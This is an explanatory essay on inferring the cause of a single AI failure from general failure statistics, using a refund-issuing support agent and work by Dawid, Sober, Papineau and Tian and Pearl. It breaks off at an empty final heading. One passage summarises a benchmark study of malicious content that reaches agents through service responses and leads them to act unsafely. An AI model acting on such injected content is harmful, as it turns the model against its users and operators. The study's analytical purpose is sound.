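# Finding the cause of a particular AI failure from evidence about failures in general

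## What is the difference between causing failures in general and causing this one?

When an AI system fails, the people who run it usually have two kinds of evidence: statistics about how often such failures happen under various conditions, and whatever facts they can recover about the incident. Causal attribution means using this evidence to infer what caused the incident. Courts, doctors and accident investigators have long done this, and statisticians and philosophers have argued for about as long over how far it can succeed. AI developers now face the same problem and most of the same disputes.

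Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent, a language model that can use software to read customers' messages, look up orders and issue refunds. The shop adds a retrieval tool, which searches the company's documents and gives the model the relevant passages. Refunds that the shop's rules forbid are the outcome of 6% of conversations with the tool and 2% without it. In one conversation with the tool on, the agent issues a forbidden refund. Did the tool cause that refund?

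The tool triples the failure rate, but that doesn't establish that it caused Tuesday's bad refund. The agent also issues bad refunds in two of every hundred conversations without the tool, and whatever causes those may still be present when the tool is on. Tuesday's refund might be one of them, or it might never have happened without the tool, and the two rates would be the same in either case.

General causation is the claim that a factor raises the rate of an outcome across a population of cases. Specific causation is the claim that the factor produced the outcome in a particular case. Philosophers call these type and token causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates the first with the claim that drowsy driving causes crashes, and the second with the claim that a particular drought caused a particular famine. Some philosophers think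 these are two different causal relations, while others think a general claim merely generalises over many specific ones.

A factor can cause failures in general without having caused this one. Drowsy driving causes crashes, yet a drowsy driver may crash because a tyre burst. People less often notice that a factor can also cause a particular failure without causing failures in general. Suppose the retrieval tool had cut bad refunds from 2% to 1%. It could still have caused Tuesday's bad refund by fetching an expired policy in a conversation that the agent would otherwise have handled correctly.

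### Four questions about one conversation

The statisticians Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, sort questions about an individual case into four kinds: forecasting, backcasting, decision and attribution.

A customer has just opened a conversation and the tool is on. Predicting whether the agent will issue a bad refund is forecasting, and if the conversation resembles those behind the statistics, the chance of one is 6%.

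Backcasting infers past events from an outcome. Suppose the agent has issued a bad refund, the log entry for the tool is missing, and the shop had the tool on in half of its conversations. If a hundred conversations with the tool yield six bad refunds and a hundred without it yield two, the probability that the tool was on is six in eight, or 75%. (This is a simple use of Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.) The tool may well have been on without affecting the refund, so the 75% doesn't answer the causal question. Dawid and Musio object for this reason to the phrase "probabilities of causes", which people have used for the results of such calculations since they began doing them.

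To decide whether to leave the tool on tomorrow, the shop compares a forecast for each choice and weighs four extra bad refunds per hundred conversations against any good the tool does. This decision question is causal because the comparison is useful only if the tool itself causes the difference in outcomes.

On Tuesday, the tool was on and the agent issued a bad refund. The shop wants to know whether the tool caused the refund, which is a question of attribution. A forecaster doesn't yet know whether there will be a refund, and a backcaster doesn't know whether the tool was on. The shop knows both facts and is uncertain only about whether one caused the other, which logs don't record.

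Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, illustrate the difference with an example about aspirin. In a well-run trial, 30% of patients who take aspirin recover from a headache within half an hour, against 12% of those who do not. Ann has a headache and is otherwise like the patients in the trial, so she can use those numbers directly when deciding to take aspirin. Suppose she takes it, the headache goes, and she wants to know whether the aspirin was the cause. She already knows that she took the pill and that she recovered, so both events have probability one, and there is no uncertain event left to assign a probability to. Dawid and colleagues note that John Stuart Mill warned in 1843 that causes of effects are much harder to study than effects of causes, and they think statisticians have mostly ignored him.

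### But for the tool

Courts often frame the attribution question as a "but for" test. Here, the test is whether the agent would have issued the refund without the tool. The question is counterfactual because it concerns what would have happened under conditions that did not hold.

Statisticians make the but-for sense of "cause" precise with potential outcomes. Each conversation has two, Y(1) with the tool and Y(0) without it, where a value of 1 means a bad refund and 0 means none. The tool caused Tuesday's refund in this sense exactly when Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. The shop has seen that Y(1) = 1, but it can never see Y(0), because Tuesday's conversation took place once, with the tool on. The shop can still ask how probable it is that Y(0) was 0, given what happened. Statisticians call this the probability of necessity.

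Unlike Ann, engineers can restore a saved copy of the conversation, switch the tool off and let the agent continue. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so a rerun is a new random sample and can't show what would have happened on Tuesday without the tool.

Y(0) also depends on what "without the tool" means. The agent might have no access to documents at all, an older search function, or the same tool with the expired policies removed, and it might issue the refund in one of these cases and refuse it in another. Dawid and Musio raise the same difficulty about a patient who fell ill while taking a drug. They ask whether she fell ill because she took 80 mg rather than 40 mg, or because she took it for three years rather than two.

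Sometimes the choice of comparison is not a factual matter. Governments have sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs caused by their silence about the dangers of smoking. The companies could reply that smokers die early and so cost the health services less. Courts have usually refused to consider this argument. They compare the actual world with one in which people live exactly as long as they did but in better health. Dawid and colleagues take this example to show that framing the question involves both policy and science. It helps an investigator to choose the comparison before arguing about the answer.

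### When the rates bear on the case

So far we have accepted the two rates without question. What we can conclude from them depends largely on whether the shop chose which conversations had the tool on or only observed which ones did.

Suppose support staff tended to switch the tool on when a conversation looked complicated, and that complicated conversations end in a bad refund 10% of the time and simple ones 1% of the time, whether or not the tool is on. If five in nine of the conversations with the tool are complicated, and one in nine of those without it, the shop will record failure rates of exactly 6% with the tool and 2% without it, even though the tool has no effect. This is confounding, a difference in failure rates that arises because the cases with and without the candidate cause (the factor under suspicion) differ in other ways. Doctors create it when they give one of two drugs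 mainly to their sicker patients. The shop could remove it by tossing a coin for each conversation to decide whether the tool is on.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) used a safety benchmark with 24,000 recorded runs to study how malicious content reaches AI agents when it succeeds in making them act unsafely. In the tasks whose route they could classify, responses from software services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks. But the benchmark's designers had put the attack in a service response in 225 of those 266 tasks, or 84.6%, so the high share is not by itself evidence that attacks through services are more likely to succeed. After adjustment for the type of attack and of unsafe behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, where 1 would mean that the route makes no difference, and the uncertainty interval ran from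 0.63 to 2.02. Pakhomov and Nijkamp drew no conclusion in either direction, which seems right.

Suppose the shop did toss coins. Its rates still come from other conversations. To apply them to Tuesday's conversation, the shop must assume exchangeability, meaning that the incident is similar enough to the reference population (the cases the rates come from) for those rates to apply. If the shop ran its experiment on people returning shoes, and Tuesday's customer was disputing a corporate invoice, 6% and 2% may be the wrong rates. The shop can narrow the reference population to invoice disputes, which helps, but each rate is then based on fewer conversations. The rates may also be wrong if the shop has updated the agent since the experiment.

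Even the right rates for the right kind of conversation leave something open, namely how Y(1) and Y(0) go together within a single conversation. Here are two ways in which a hundred conversations might divide:

| Outcome of the conversation | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad refund with the tool or without it | 2 | 0 |
| Bad refund only with the tool | 4 | 6 |
| Bad refund only without the tool | 0 | 2 |
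| No bad refund either way | 94 | 92 |

Under both divisions, six conversations fail with the tool and two fail without it, so an experiment that measures only those two rates cannot distinguish A from B. But the tool causes four of the six failures that occur when it is on under A, and all six under B. Monotonicity is the assumption that the candidate cause never prevents a failure that would otherwise have happened. It holds under A but not under B, where the tool prevents two failures.

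The shop probably cannot check whether monotonicity holds. Dawid and Musio discuss an assumption of the same form about patients in a trial (that nobody takes a drug only when the trial has not assigned it to them). They point out that it is generally untestable, because nobody can observe both outcomes on one occasion. Monotonicity also looks doubtful for a retrieval tool, because showing an agent the refund policy is meant to stop some bad refunds and presumably sometimes does.

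### Two hurdles in court

The distinction mattered in a long American lawsuit that began in 2014. More than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. As Dawid and Musio describe it, the plaintiffs had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs.

On general causation, the trial court let the plaintiffs' expert testify that the drug causes diabetes at the 80 mg dose. It did not allow that testimony for 10, 20 or 40 mg because it found the evidence of an association at those doses too weak.

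The plaintiffs did worse on specific causation. In one of the test cases, the plaintiff's expert relied mainly on the evidence that Lipitor can cause diabetes and on the fact that this woman developed the disease after taking it. The expert also considered her weight, age and family history. But some of her risk factors raise the risk of diabetes far more than Lipitor does, and the court excluded the testimony because the expert had not adequately explained why those factors alone were not responsible. On appeal, the judges reasoned that even if a drug raises the risk among people who have all the other risk factors, it does not follow that the drug contributed to the illness of one such person. If it did, nobody would ever need separate evidence of specific causation.

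The trial court then asked whether any remaining plaintiff had better evidence. According to the case summary in Justia's *Plaintiffs Appealing Case Management Order 100 v. Pfizer, Inc* (2018), some of the women showed only that they had no diabetes before taking Lipitor, had it afterwards, and lacked certain risk factors. The court rejected this evidence, and in June 2018 the federal appeals court upheld the decision to rule for Pfizer without a trial. The appeals court found that the plaintiffs had not produced adequate evidence that Lipitor caused their own diabetes, but it did not rule out that the drug had caused diabetes in someone. A shop has roughly the same evidence as those women if it blames a tool for a bad refund because the tool was on, the refund followed, and the shop had not seen one like it before.

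### Root causes and blame

People who ask for the cause of a failure often want more than a but-for cause, because a single failure can have many. Perhaps Tuesday's refund would not have gone out if the tool had not fetched an expired policy at step 3, if the agent had checked the purchase date at step 6, or if it had asked a human before paying at step 9. The "root cause" is the earliest point whose correction would have prevented the failure, which here is step 3.

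In research on AI agents, this idea is called the decisive error. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a mistake in a failed run as decisive if replacing that step with a correct one would make the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the principal cause.

The earliest step that caused a failure is not always the first thing that went wrong. *AgentRx* (2026) describes a run in which a web-browsing agent had trouble opening some documents at step 3, which the dataset of Zhang and colleagues labels as the cause of the failure. The agent got past that trouble, and the run failed later for a different reason. Picking the step also takes judgement, and the three experts who labelled the dataset were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. A label alone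 doesn't test whether the step caused the failure. To test this for *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, annotators rewrote the suspect step and let the agent continue from there. *TrajAudit* presents the result as evidence that the step lay on a causal path to the failure, but not as proof that it was the only cause.

Engineers in other fields look for earlier causes. NASA's *Using Root-Cause Analysis to Understand Failures* (2004) defines root causes as the events, conditions or organisational factors that created the direct cause. By that standard, step 3 is only where the problem entered the conversation, and the root cause may be that nobody at the shop was responsible for deleting expired policies.

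Knowing what caused a failure does not settle who is to blame for it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, imagines ten marksmen who shoot at a prisoner. One has live bullets, nine have blanks, and none of them knows which he has. Only the marksman with live bullets causes the death, but all ten bear the same degree of blame, one tenth, because blame depends on what a person knew. In law it may depend more on what the person should have known. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient has caused the death, but may not deserve blame if the doctor had no way of knowing about the side effect. Similarly, the retrieval tool may have caused Tuesday's refund even if the shop was careful. Whether anyone at the shop is to blame depends on whether they had seen the rise from 2% to 6%, or should have looked for it.

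## How far does a cause's general strength support blaming it for one failure?

Suppose the shop learns from its coin-toss experiment that the retrieval tool raises the rate of bad refunds from 2% to 6%. That should give the shop some reason to blame the tool for Tuesday's refund. If the tool had raised the rate to 90%, few people would look for another cause. The philosophers Elliott Sober and David Papineau disagreed about how much the general rate should count in *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation* (1986). Sober proposed a rule that turns the strength of a cause across a population into a score for blaming it in one case. Papineau replied that such a score leaves out most of what an investigator needs to know.

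### Raising the probability in every context

Sober started from the probabilistic theory of causation, which I. J. Good, Patrick Suppes and others developed from the 1960s for causes that make their effects more likely without guaranteeing them. The crudest version would count the tool as a cause simply because 6% is more than 2%. But confounding can produce that gap on its own, as it did when staff switched the tool on mostly for complicated conversations. The theory therefore compares like with like. A background context is one full combination of the other factors that affect the outcome, such as a complicated conversation with a new customer. A factor C is a positive cause of an outcome E in a population if, for every background context B,

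P(E | C and B) > P(E | not-C and B)

where the vertical bar means "given". In the confounded example, the tool raised the probability neither in complicated conversations nor in simple ones, so by this definition it was not a cause.

If a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every context, then striking matches does not cause them to light, because striking a match doesn't raise the probability of a flame where there is no oxygen. Weinberger notes this in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*. Sober thought a weaker version more plausible, in which a cause must raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none. Even that may be too strict to count the retrieval tool as a cause of bad refunds, since the tool probably prevents some of them.

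Philosophers argued for years about whether an average effect across mixed contexts counts as causal. Ellery Eells called such an average "a sorry excuse for a causal concept" and wanted to divide a population until the factor worked in one direction throughout each part. John Dupré thought an average was good enough. Weinberger argues that the dispute stopped mattering once researchers had causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. With a graph, researchers can work out what to hold fixed to remove confounding without first deciding whether the factor affects everyone in the same direction. The shop can therefore treat its four-point increase as a real average effect of the tool, even if the tool helps in some conversations.

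### The Connecting Principle

An average effect still doesn't settle what happened on Tuesday. Sober held that general and specific causation are different relations, but that one is evidence for the other. His Connecting Principle applies when C has occurred and E has followed. It sets the support for the claim that this C caused this E equal to the strength of C as a cause of E in the population. He defined strength, m, as the average difference that C makes to the probability of E, with each context weighted by how common it is:

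m = Σ [P(E | C and B) − P(E | not-C and B)] × P(B)

Σ means the sum of the results for all the contexts. This sum lies between −1 and 1, and is negative for a factor that tends to prevent the outcome.

Imagine that only one feature of a conversation matters to bad refunds apart from the tool, namely whether the customer is disputing an invoice.

| Kind of conversation | Share of conversations | Bad refunds with the tool | Bad refunds without it | Difference |
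|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice dispute | 20% | 18% | 2% | 0.16 |
| Anything else | 80% | 3% | 2% | 0.01 |
| All | 100% | 6% | 2% | 0.04 |

The strength of the tool is 0.2 × 0.16 plus 0.8 × 0.01, which is 0.04. The shop can get the same answer without knowing anything about invoices by subtracting 0.02 from 0.06. This works because the coin tosses give conversations with and without the tool the same mix of contexts, apart from chance variation. In the confounded example, the subtraction also gives 0.04, but the formula gives zero.

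Sober used the difference between the two probabilities rather than their ratio, for reasons he took from Wesley Salmon. A factor that raises a probability from 0.25 to 0.75 seems more powerful than one that raises it from 0.001 to 0.003, although both triple it.

### Which conversations to count

The score depends on the reference population, and Sober's rule is to choose that population using everything known about the case. If the shop knows only that the tool was on, Tuesday's score is 0.04. The score rises to 0.16 if the shop learns that the customer was disputing an invoice, and falls to 0.01 if it learns that the customer wasn't. Learning this changes the score without changing anything that happened on Tuesday. That's acceptable in a measure of evidence, because evidence changes as people learn more, but it means the score isn't a fact about the refund itself.

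An investigator often knows that some factor matters but not whether it was present. Sober's example is Harry, a smoker who has had a heart attack and whose exercise habits may be unknown. Sober suggested weighting each possibility by how common it is in the population, but admitted that this is defensible only if those frequencies bear on Harry's own chances.

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class one puts it in. People usually raise this as an objection to the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it. Hans Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class for which one has reliable figures. Tuesday's customer might have been disputing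 an invoice and writing in Polish. The shop may have records of hundreds of invoice disputes and hundreds of conversations in Polish, with a different score for each group, but only three conversations that belong to both, too few for a reliable figure. Reichenbach's advice doesn't tell the shop which of the two large groups to use. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* concludes that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who must make predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual. The shop is asking about a single conversation, so the problem remains.

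### Two suspects

The principle is more useful when there are several possible causes. Harry also ate a lot of cholesterol. To compare the two causes, Sober asked how much lower the probability of a heart attack would be for someone like Harry who didn't smoke, and for someone like him who ate less cholesterol. Both comparisons start from the same probability, so smoking gets the higher score exactly when smokers who eat less cholesterol are more likely to have a heart attack than non-smokers who eat a lot of it.

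Say the shop had also told the agent to be generous to unhappy customers, and this instruction was in force on Tuesday. Bad refunds occur in 10% of conversations with both the tool and the instruction, 6% with the tool alone, 3% with the instruction alone and 2% with neither. Removing the tool lowers the rate from 10% to 3%, a drop of 7 percentage points. Removing the instruction lowers it from 10% to 6%, a drop of 4 points. By the Connecting Principle, the shop has more reason to blame the tool. *The Temporal Logic of Token Causes* (Kleinberg and Mishra, 2010) uses this idea in an automated method for ranking causes, with limits on how long a cause may take to produce its effect.

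Sober's best example is an infection. Two infected people arrive in a community that has never met the disease, and a third person later falls ill. If one newcomer is much more contagious than the other, that one is the more plausible source. The third person presumably caught the disease from just one of them, but many failures have no such single source. If two factors work in basically the same way, Sober wrote, asking which one caused the outcome may be like asking whether a match lit because it was dry or because there was oxygen. Tuesday's refund could easily be like the match. The tool may have fetched an old, lenient policy, and the instruction may have encouraged the agent to follow it. Sober let investigators include "both together" among the possible causes, and that option may then get the highest score.

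He also distinguished this question from what Dawid and Musio call backcasting. Suppose smoking is a stronger cause of heart attacks than eating cholesterol, but nearly all smokers exercise hard, which protects them so well that they have fewer heart attacks than non-smokers. If we know that Harry smoked, ate cholesterol and exercised, we should blame smoking for his heart attack, but if we know only that he had a heart attack, we should guess that he ate cholesterol.

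### The golf ball and the plant

A squirrel kicks a golf ball that is rolling towards the hole. The kick makes the ball much less likely to go in, but it ricochets and drops in anyway. In Sober's view, the kick caused the ball to go in. Spraying a healthy plant with defoliant also makes it less likely to survive, but if the plant does survive, nobody says that the spray caused its survival. If Sober was right about both cases, probabilities alone cannot show whether an event caused an outcome, since both events made the outcome less likely. Energy transfer doesn't distinguish the cases either, because both the squirrel and the defoliant transfer some energy.

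The example is awkward for his principle, which gives the kick a negative score even though he believed the kick was a cause. This isn't a contradiction, because evidence can be misleading, but anyone who watched the ball has much better evidence than the score.

Papineau thought the ball went in despite the kick, much as a fat child may become a thin man despite having been fat. Beebee (1998), in *Do causes raise the chances of effects?*, found philosophers who call the kick a cause, philosophers who deny it, and one who held both that the kick was a cause and that the ball went in despite it. Eells changed sides, agreeing with Sober in 1983 but disagreeing by 1991. Beebee concludes that common sense can't settle whether the kick was a cause.

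She also gives a clearer example of the opposite mismatch, where an event raises the probability of an outcome without causing it. One person poisons a man's soup and another poisons his coffee. The man tosses a coin to decide which to have, drinks the coffee and dies. Poisoning the soup raised the chance of his death from one half to one, but it did not kill him because he did not eat the soup. Likewise, if the agent never called a tool, the tool did not cause Tuesday's refund, even if it has a high score.

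### Papineau's reply

Papineau held that Harry's smoking caused his heart attack if it raised the chance of one, given everything else that was true of Harry at the time. He saw no need for an extra relation between the single events. If Harry's cholesterol also raised the chance, both were causes, and there is no further question about which one "really" did it. On this view, investigators are uncertain only because they don't know enough about Harry.

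When two known causes are present, this leaves four possibilities. Depending on Harry's circumstances, only the smoking may have made a difference, or only the cholesterol, or both, or neither. Population statistics are compatible with all four, so which seems likely depends on what one assumes about the other causes. Someone who thinks heart attacks are partly a matter of chance will tend to suppose that both factors raised Harry's chance. Someone who thinks prior conditions always determine them will probably suppose that one factor or the other made the difference. Sober's ranking doesn't rest on any such assumption, and Papineau didn't see how anyone could reach a conclusion about Harry without one.

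Researchers almost never know all the factors that matter, so their probabilities average over unlike cases. A randomised experiment can show that the tool raises the probability of a bad refund in some conversations, but not that it did so in this one. Suppose that in one conversation in twenty the search returns an expired policy and the tool adds 80 percentage points to the chance of a bad refund, and that in all the others it adds nothing. The average increase is again 0.04, but the true increase in Tuesday's conversation was either 0.80 or zero. This seems to be the most damaging of Papineau's objections, because software often fails this way, with a cause that has a large effect in a few cases and none in the rest.

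Papineau also objected to likelihood, which Sober used to define support precisely. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and it doesn't depend on how common the supposed cause is. Suppose that 10% of people have heart attacks, including 20% of those with high cholesterol and 90% of smokers. Judged by likelihood, a heart attack then seems to be a sign of smoking. But if half the population has high cholesterol and only one person in a million smokes, the probability that a heart-attack victim smoked is nine in a million. That figure is correct for a victim whose habits we don't know. Papineau conceded that the problem goes away once we know that both causes were present, and the shop does know that its tool was on.

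Sober noticed another problem with his use of likelihood. The claim that smoking caused Harry's heart attack implies that Harry had one, so the heart attack has a probability of one given that claim. The same is true of every rival claim of the same form, so likelihood can't favor one over another. Sober's remedy was to describe the connection without mentioning the outcome. For example, we can say that two people came into contact without saying whether one infected the other. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this for Harry. It may be easier for the shop, because "the model received the passage that the tool found" describes a connection without saying what the agent did next.

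### What a score of 0.04 means

Sober ended his half of the exchange "by no means confident" in the principle, which he said might need further assumptions. Later philosophers have mostly wanted more facts about the individual case. Russo and Williamson (2010), in *Generic versus Single-case Causality*, warn that reasoning this way from the general to the particular risks something like the ecological fallacy, which is inferring facts about individuals from facts about groups. In the 1930 US census, for example, states with more immigrants had higher literacy, even though immigrants were less likely to be literate than other people. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate.

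Eells went further and held that we learn "very little (if anything)" about single cases from general claims about causes. Russo and Williamson reject that too, because pathologists reason from general claims all the time. A pathologist who finds a deep stab wound in the aorta and a few light fractures uses general knowledge of the circulation to conclude that the victim bled to death, but also relies on having examined the body. A doctor who signs a death certificate without an autopsy may have to name the most probable cause, so a man with chronic bronchitis and a recent heart attack is recorded as having died of the heart attack. That is close to Sober's method. At least a third of British and American death certificates are wrong, though some of those errors may not come from ranking causes in this way.

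Papineau still thinks that general claims are too coarse to settle single cases, but *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau 2025) also explains what a number like 0.04 measures. Suppose that prior conditions determine every outcome, that the tool is independent of the other causes of bad refunds, and that it never prevents one. Then 0.04 is the probability that the tool will make the difference between a bad refund and none in a conversation we know nothing about yet. If outcomes are partly random, 0.04 is the average amount by which the tool raises the chance of a bad refund. This makes it the right number for deciding whether to leave the tool on tomorrow.

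On Tuesday, however, the bad refund has already happened. Under the same assumptions, and if the rates apply, the probability that it would not have happened without the tool (the probability of necessity) is four in six rather than four in a hundred.

The score is still useful for ranking possible causes. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, warn against simply assigning a population average to one person, since the same meal can have opposite effects on two people's blood sugar. But they defend grading causes, because scientists usually have far too many to choose from. One map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. They also cite experiments in which people were completely confident that something was a weak cause, so the strength of a cause differs from confidence that it operated. Scores of 0.07 for the tool and 0.04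 for the instruction give the shop a reason to examine the tool first, but don't justify telling the customer that there is a 7% chance the tool was to blame.

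## How likely is it that the failure would not have happened without the cause?

The shop knows that Tuesday's bad refund went out and wants to know how likely it is that this would not have happened with the tool off. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) showed how to calculate a range for this probability from failure rates. If conversations were randomly assigned to have the tool on or off, failure rates of 6% with it on and 2% with it off put the probability between 0.67 and 1. More data of the same kind will not narrow that range.

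### Necessity and sufficiency

Tian and Pearl used three probabilities that Pearl had defined in 1999. As before, Y(1) and Y(0) are a conversation's outcomes with and without the tool, and an outcome of 1 means a bad refund.

| Probability | Definition | What the shop would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity (PN) | P(Y(0) = 0), given that the tool was on and there was a bad refund | How likely is it that there would have been no bad refund without the tool? |
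| Sufficiency (PS) | P(Y(1) = 1), given that the tool was off and there was no bad refund | This conversation went well. How likely is it that the tool would have spoiled it? |
| Necessity and sufficiency (PNS) | P(Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0) | In a conversation we know nothing about, how likely is it that the tool makes the difference? |

If the tool makes the difference in a conversation, then either the tool was on and the conversation failed, or it was off and the conversation went well. That gives an equation connecting the three:

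PNS = P(tool on, bad refund) × PN + P(tool off, no bad refund) × PS

A cause can score high on necessity and low on sufficiency. The retrieval tool is an example, because most of the bad refunds that occur with it on would not have occurred without it, but most conversations with it on go well.

### The number no experiment can supply

Imagine a hundred conversations, and suppose we could see how each would end both with the tool and without it.

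| | No bad refund without the tool | Bad refund without the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad refund with the tool | x | 6 − x | 6 |
| No bad refund with the tool | 98 − x | x − 4 | 94 |
| Total | 98 | 2 | 100 |

The coin-toss experiment gives the totals but not x, the number of conversations that would end in a bad refund with the tool but not without it. We can't observe x because each conversation takes place only once, either with the tool or without it. Running the experiment on a million conversations would make the totals more precise, but x would be just as uncertain.

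No cell can be negative, so x is between 4 and 6. PN is x divided by the 6 conversations that fail with the tool on, which gives 0.67 to 1. PNS is x divided by 100, which gives 0.04 to 0.06, and PS is x divided by 98, which gives 0.041 to 0.061. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) fills in the same table for Ann, who took aspirin for a headache. If 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without it, the probability that her headache would have persisted without the pill is between 0.6 and 1.

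The general rule uses the relative risk (RR), which is the failure rate with the candidate cause divided by the rate without it:

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, P(no failure without the cause) / P(failure with the cause))

The lower bound holds because the failures that would have happened anyway can't outnumber the failures that happen without the cause. For the refund, at most two of the six would have happened anyway. The upper bound holds because the cause can make the difference only in cases that would otherwise have succeeded. The upper bound matters when failure is common. Suppose a coding agent fails 90% of its tasks with a new planning module and 40% without it. Only 60 tasks in a hundred would have succeeded without the module, so it can have made the difference in at most 60 of the 90 failures, and PN lies between 0.56 and 0.67.

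The upper bound drops below 1 only when the failure rates with and without the cause add up to more than 100%. That never happens for rare failures, so their rates can support blaming a cause but can't rule it out. If bad refunds ran at 2% with the tool and 2% without it, PN could still be anything from 0 to 1, because the tool might cause two bad refunds in every hundred conversations and prevent two others.

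Tian and Pearl also proved that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions or other kinds of data. A conversation can respond to the tool in four ways, and the tool can be on or off, so there are eight combinations whose proportions are unknown. They used a computer program to find the smallest and largest PN among all the sets of proportions that fit the data. Both ends of the range fit the data perfectly, so the data can't rule out either.

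### When the lower bound is exact

The cell marked x − 4 counts the conversations in which the tool prevents a bad refund. Monotonicity means this cell is zero, so x is 4 and PN is exactly 1 − 1/RR, or 0.67. Epidemiologists often call this quantity the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl think the name is a mistake, because the formula only compares two rates and measures attribution only if there is no confounding and the cause never prevents the outcome. Researchers who use it rarely state either assumption.

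An investigator who doubts monotonicity should raise the estimate. Suppose the retrieval tool prevents one bad refund per hundred conversations. It must then cause five to bring the total from two to six, so PN is 5/6. Since the tool probably prevents some bad refunds, 0.67 is best read as a minimum.

### When staff choose the tool

These bounds require no confounding in Tuesday's conversation, as well as in the conversations behind the rates. Dawid and colleagues use Ann's headache to explain why. Ann already knows how bad it is, so she learns nothing new about it from her own decision to take aspirin. But an onlooker who sees her take it may infer that the headache is severe and that she was less likely than the trial's patients to recover, with or without the pill. Likewise, if staff switched the tool on because Tuesday's conversation looked complicated, the fact that it was on is evidence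 about how the conversation would have gone without it.

Tian and Pearl handle this by combining a randomized experiment with records of what happened when people chose for themselves. Suppose staff use the tool in half of all conversations, and the records show bad refunds in 6% of conversations with the tool and 2% of those without it. The shop then turns the tool off in a random sample of conversations and finds bad refunds in 3% of them.

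Suppose staff use the tool in 100 of 200 ordinary conversations and leave it off in the other 100. Based on the experiment, six of the 200 would end in a bad refund if nobody used the tool. The records show that two of those six are in the group without the tool, so the other four must be in the group with it. Six conversations in the group with the tool did end in a bad refund, so at least two of them would not have done so without it. The lower bound on PN is therefore 2/6, or 0.33, half of what it was before.

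As formulas, the bounds are:

PN ≥ [P(bad refund) − P(bad refund with the tool forced off)] / P(tool on, bad refund) = (0.04 − 0.03) / 0.03 = 0.33

PN ≤ [P(no bad refund with the tool forced off) − P(tool off, no bad refund)] / P(tool on, bad refund) = (0.97 − 0.49) / 0.03 = 16

No probability exceeds 1, so the upper bound is 1 and the range runs from 0.33 to 1. If the formula for the lower bound gives a negative number, that bound is 0. The shop doesn't need an experiment with the tool forced on. The experimental 3% describes all conversations, while the recorded 6% describes only those for which staff wanted the tool. Those conversations would have failed 4% of the time without the tool, so the shop can't divide 3% by 6% and conclude that PN is at least 0.5.

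An error of one percentage point in the rate without the tool moved the bound by 33 points. Tian and Pearl warn about this sensitivity. The formula divides the error by the probability that the tool is on and the refund is bad, which is 0.03 here, so a little confounding moves the bound more when the failure is rarer.

The combined data also provide a partial check on monotonicity, the assumption that the tool never prevents a bad refund. Bad refunds make up 4% of all recorded conversations. If monotonicity holds, turning the tool off everywhere can't raise that rate. A rate of 5% in the experiment with the tool off would have refuted monotonicity. The observed rate of 3% is consistent with it but doesn't confirm it.

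Correcting for people's choices can also raise the estimate, as in an imaginary lawsuit that Tian and Pearl describe. Mr A took a drug and died. In a clinical trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, which suggests a PN of only 12.5% if the drug never prevents a death. But among patients who decide for themselves, half take the drug, and 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of 2,000 of these patients would die if nobody took it. All 28 of those deaths occur among the 1,000 non-users, so no user would have died without the drug. It therefore killed both of the users who died, including Mr A.

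Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers. A small change in those numbers would also remove the certainty. If 15 of every 1,000 trial patients without the drug had died, instead of 14, the lower bound would have been 0 instead of 1.

They use the same data to illustrate sufficiency. Mr B has survived without the drug and is thinking of starting it. The risk for someone like him lies between 0.2% and 3.1%. Neither the 0.2% seen among users nor the 1.6% in the trial gives his risk, because he avoided the drug and survived, which is evidence about how he would respond to it.

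### Why the support score was only 0.04

Sober's support score of 0.04 and the PN of at least 0.67 come from the same coin-toss rates. If the tool never prevents a bad refund, the score equals the tool's PNS, which covers all conversations. Dividing the score by 0.06, the chance of a bad refund with the tool on, gives a PN of 0.67, which covers only the conversations that failed with the tool on.

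The two measures can rank causes differently. A factor that raises a failure rate from 40% to 50% has a score of 0.10, more than twice the tool's, but its PN may be as low as 0.20, since up to four-fifths of the failures would have happened anyway. PN has the same bounds, 0.67 to 1, whether the rate rises from 0.25 to 0.75 or from 0.001 to 0.003. This pair of cases led Sober to prefer differences to ratios. For attribution, though, the equal bounds seem right, because the failure has already happened and its rarity beforehand no longer matters.

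The score and the lower bound on PN always rank two suspected causes of the same incident in the same order, because both comparisons start from the same failure rate. In the example, removing the tool cut the rate from 10% to 3% and removing the generous instruction cut it to 6%, so PN is at least 0.7 for the tool and 0.4 for the instruction. These add up to more than 1 because an outcome can have several but-for causes at once, as Dawid and colleagues point out about a smoker with lung cancer who also lived beside a polluted road. A PN of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the tool was 70% responsible for the failure.

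### The doubling of risk

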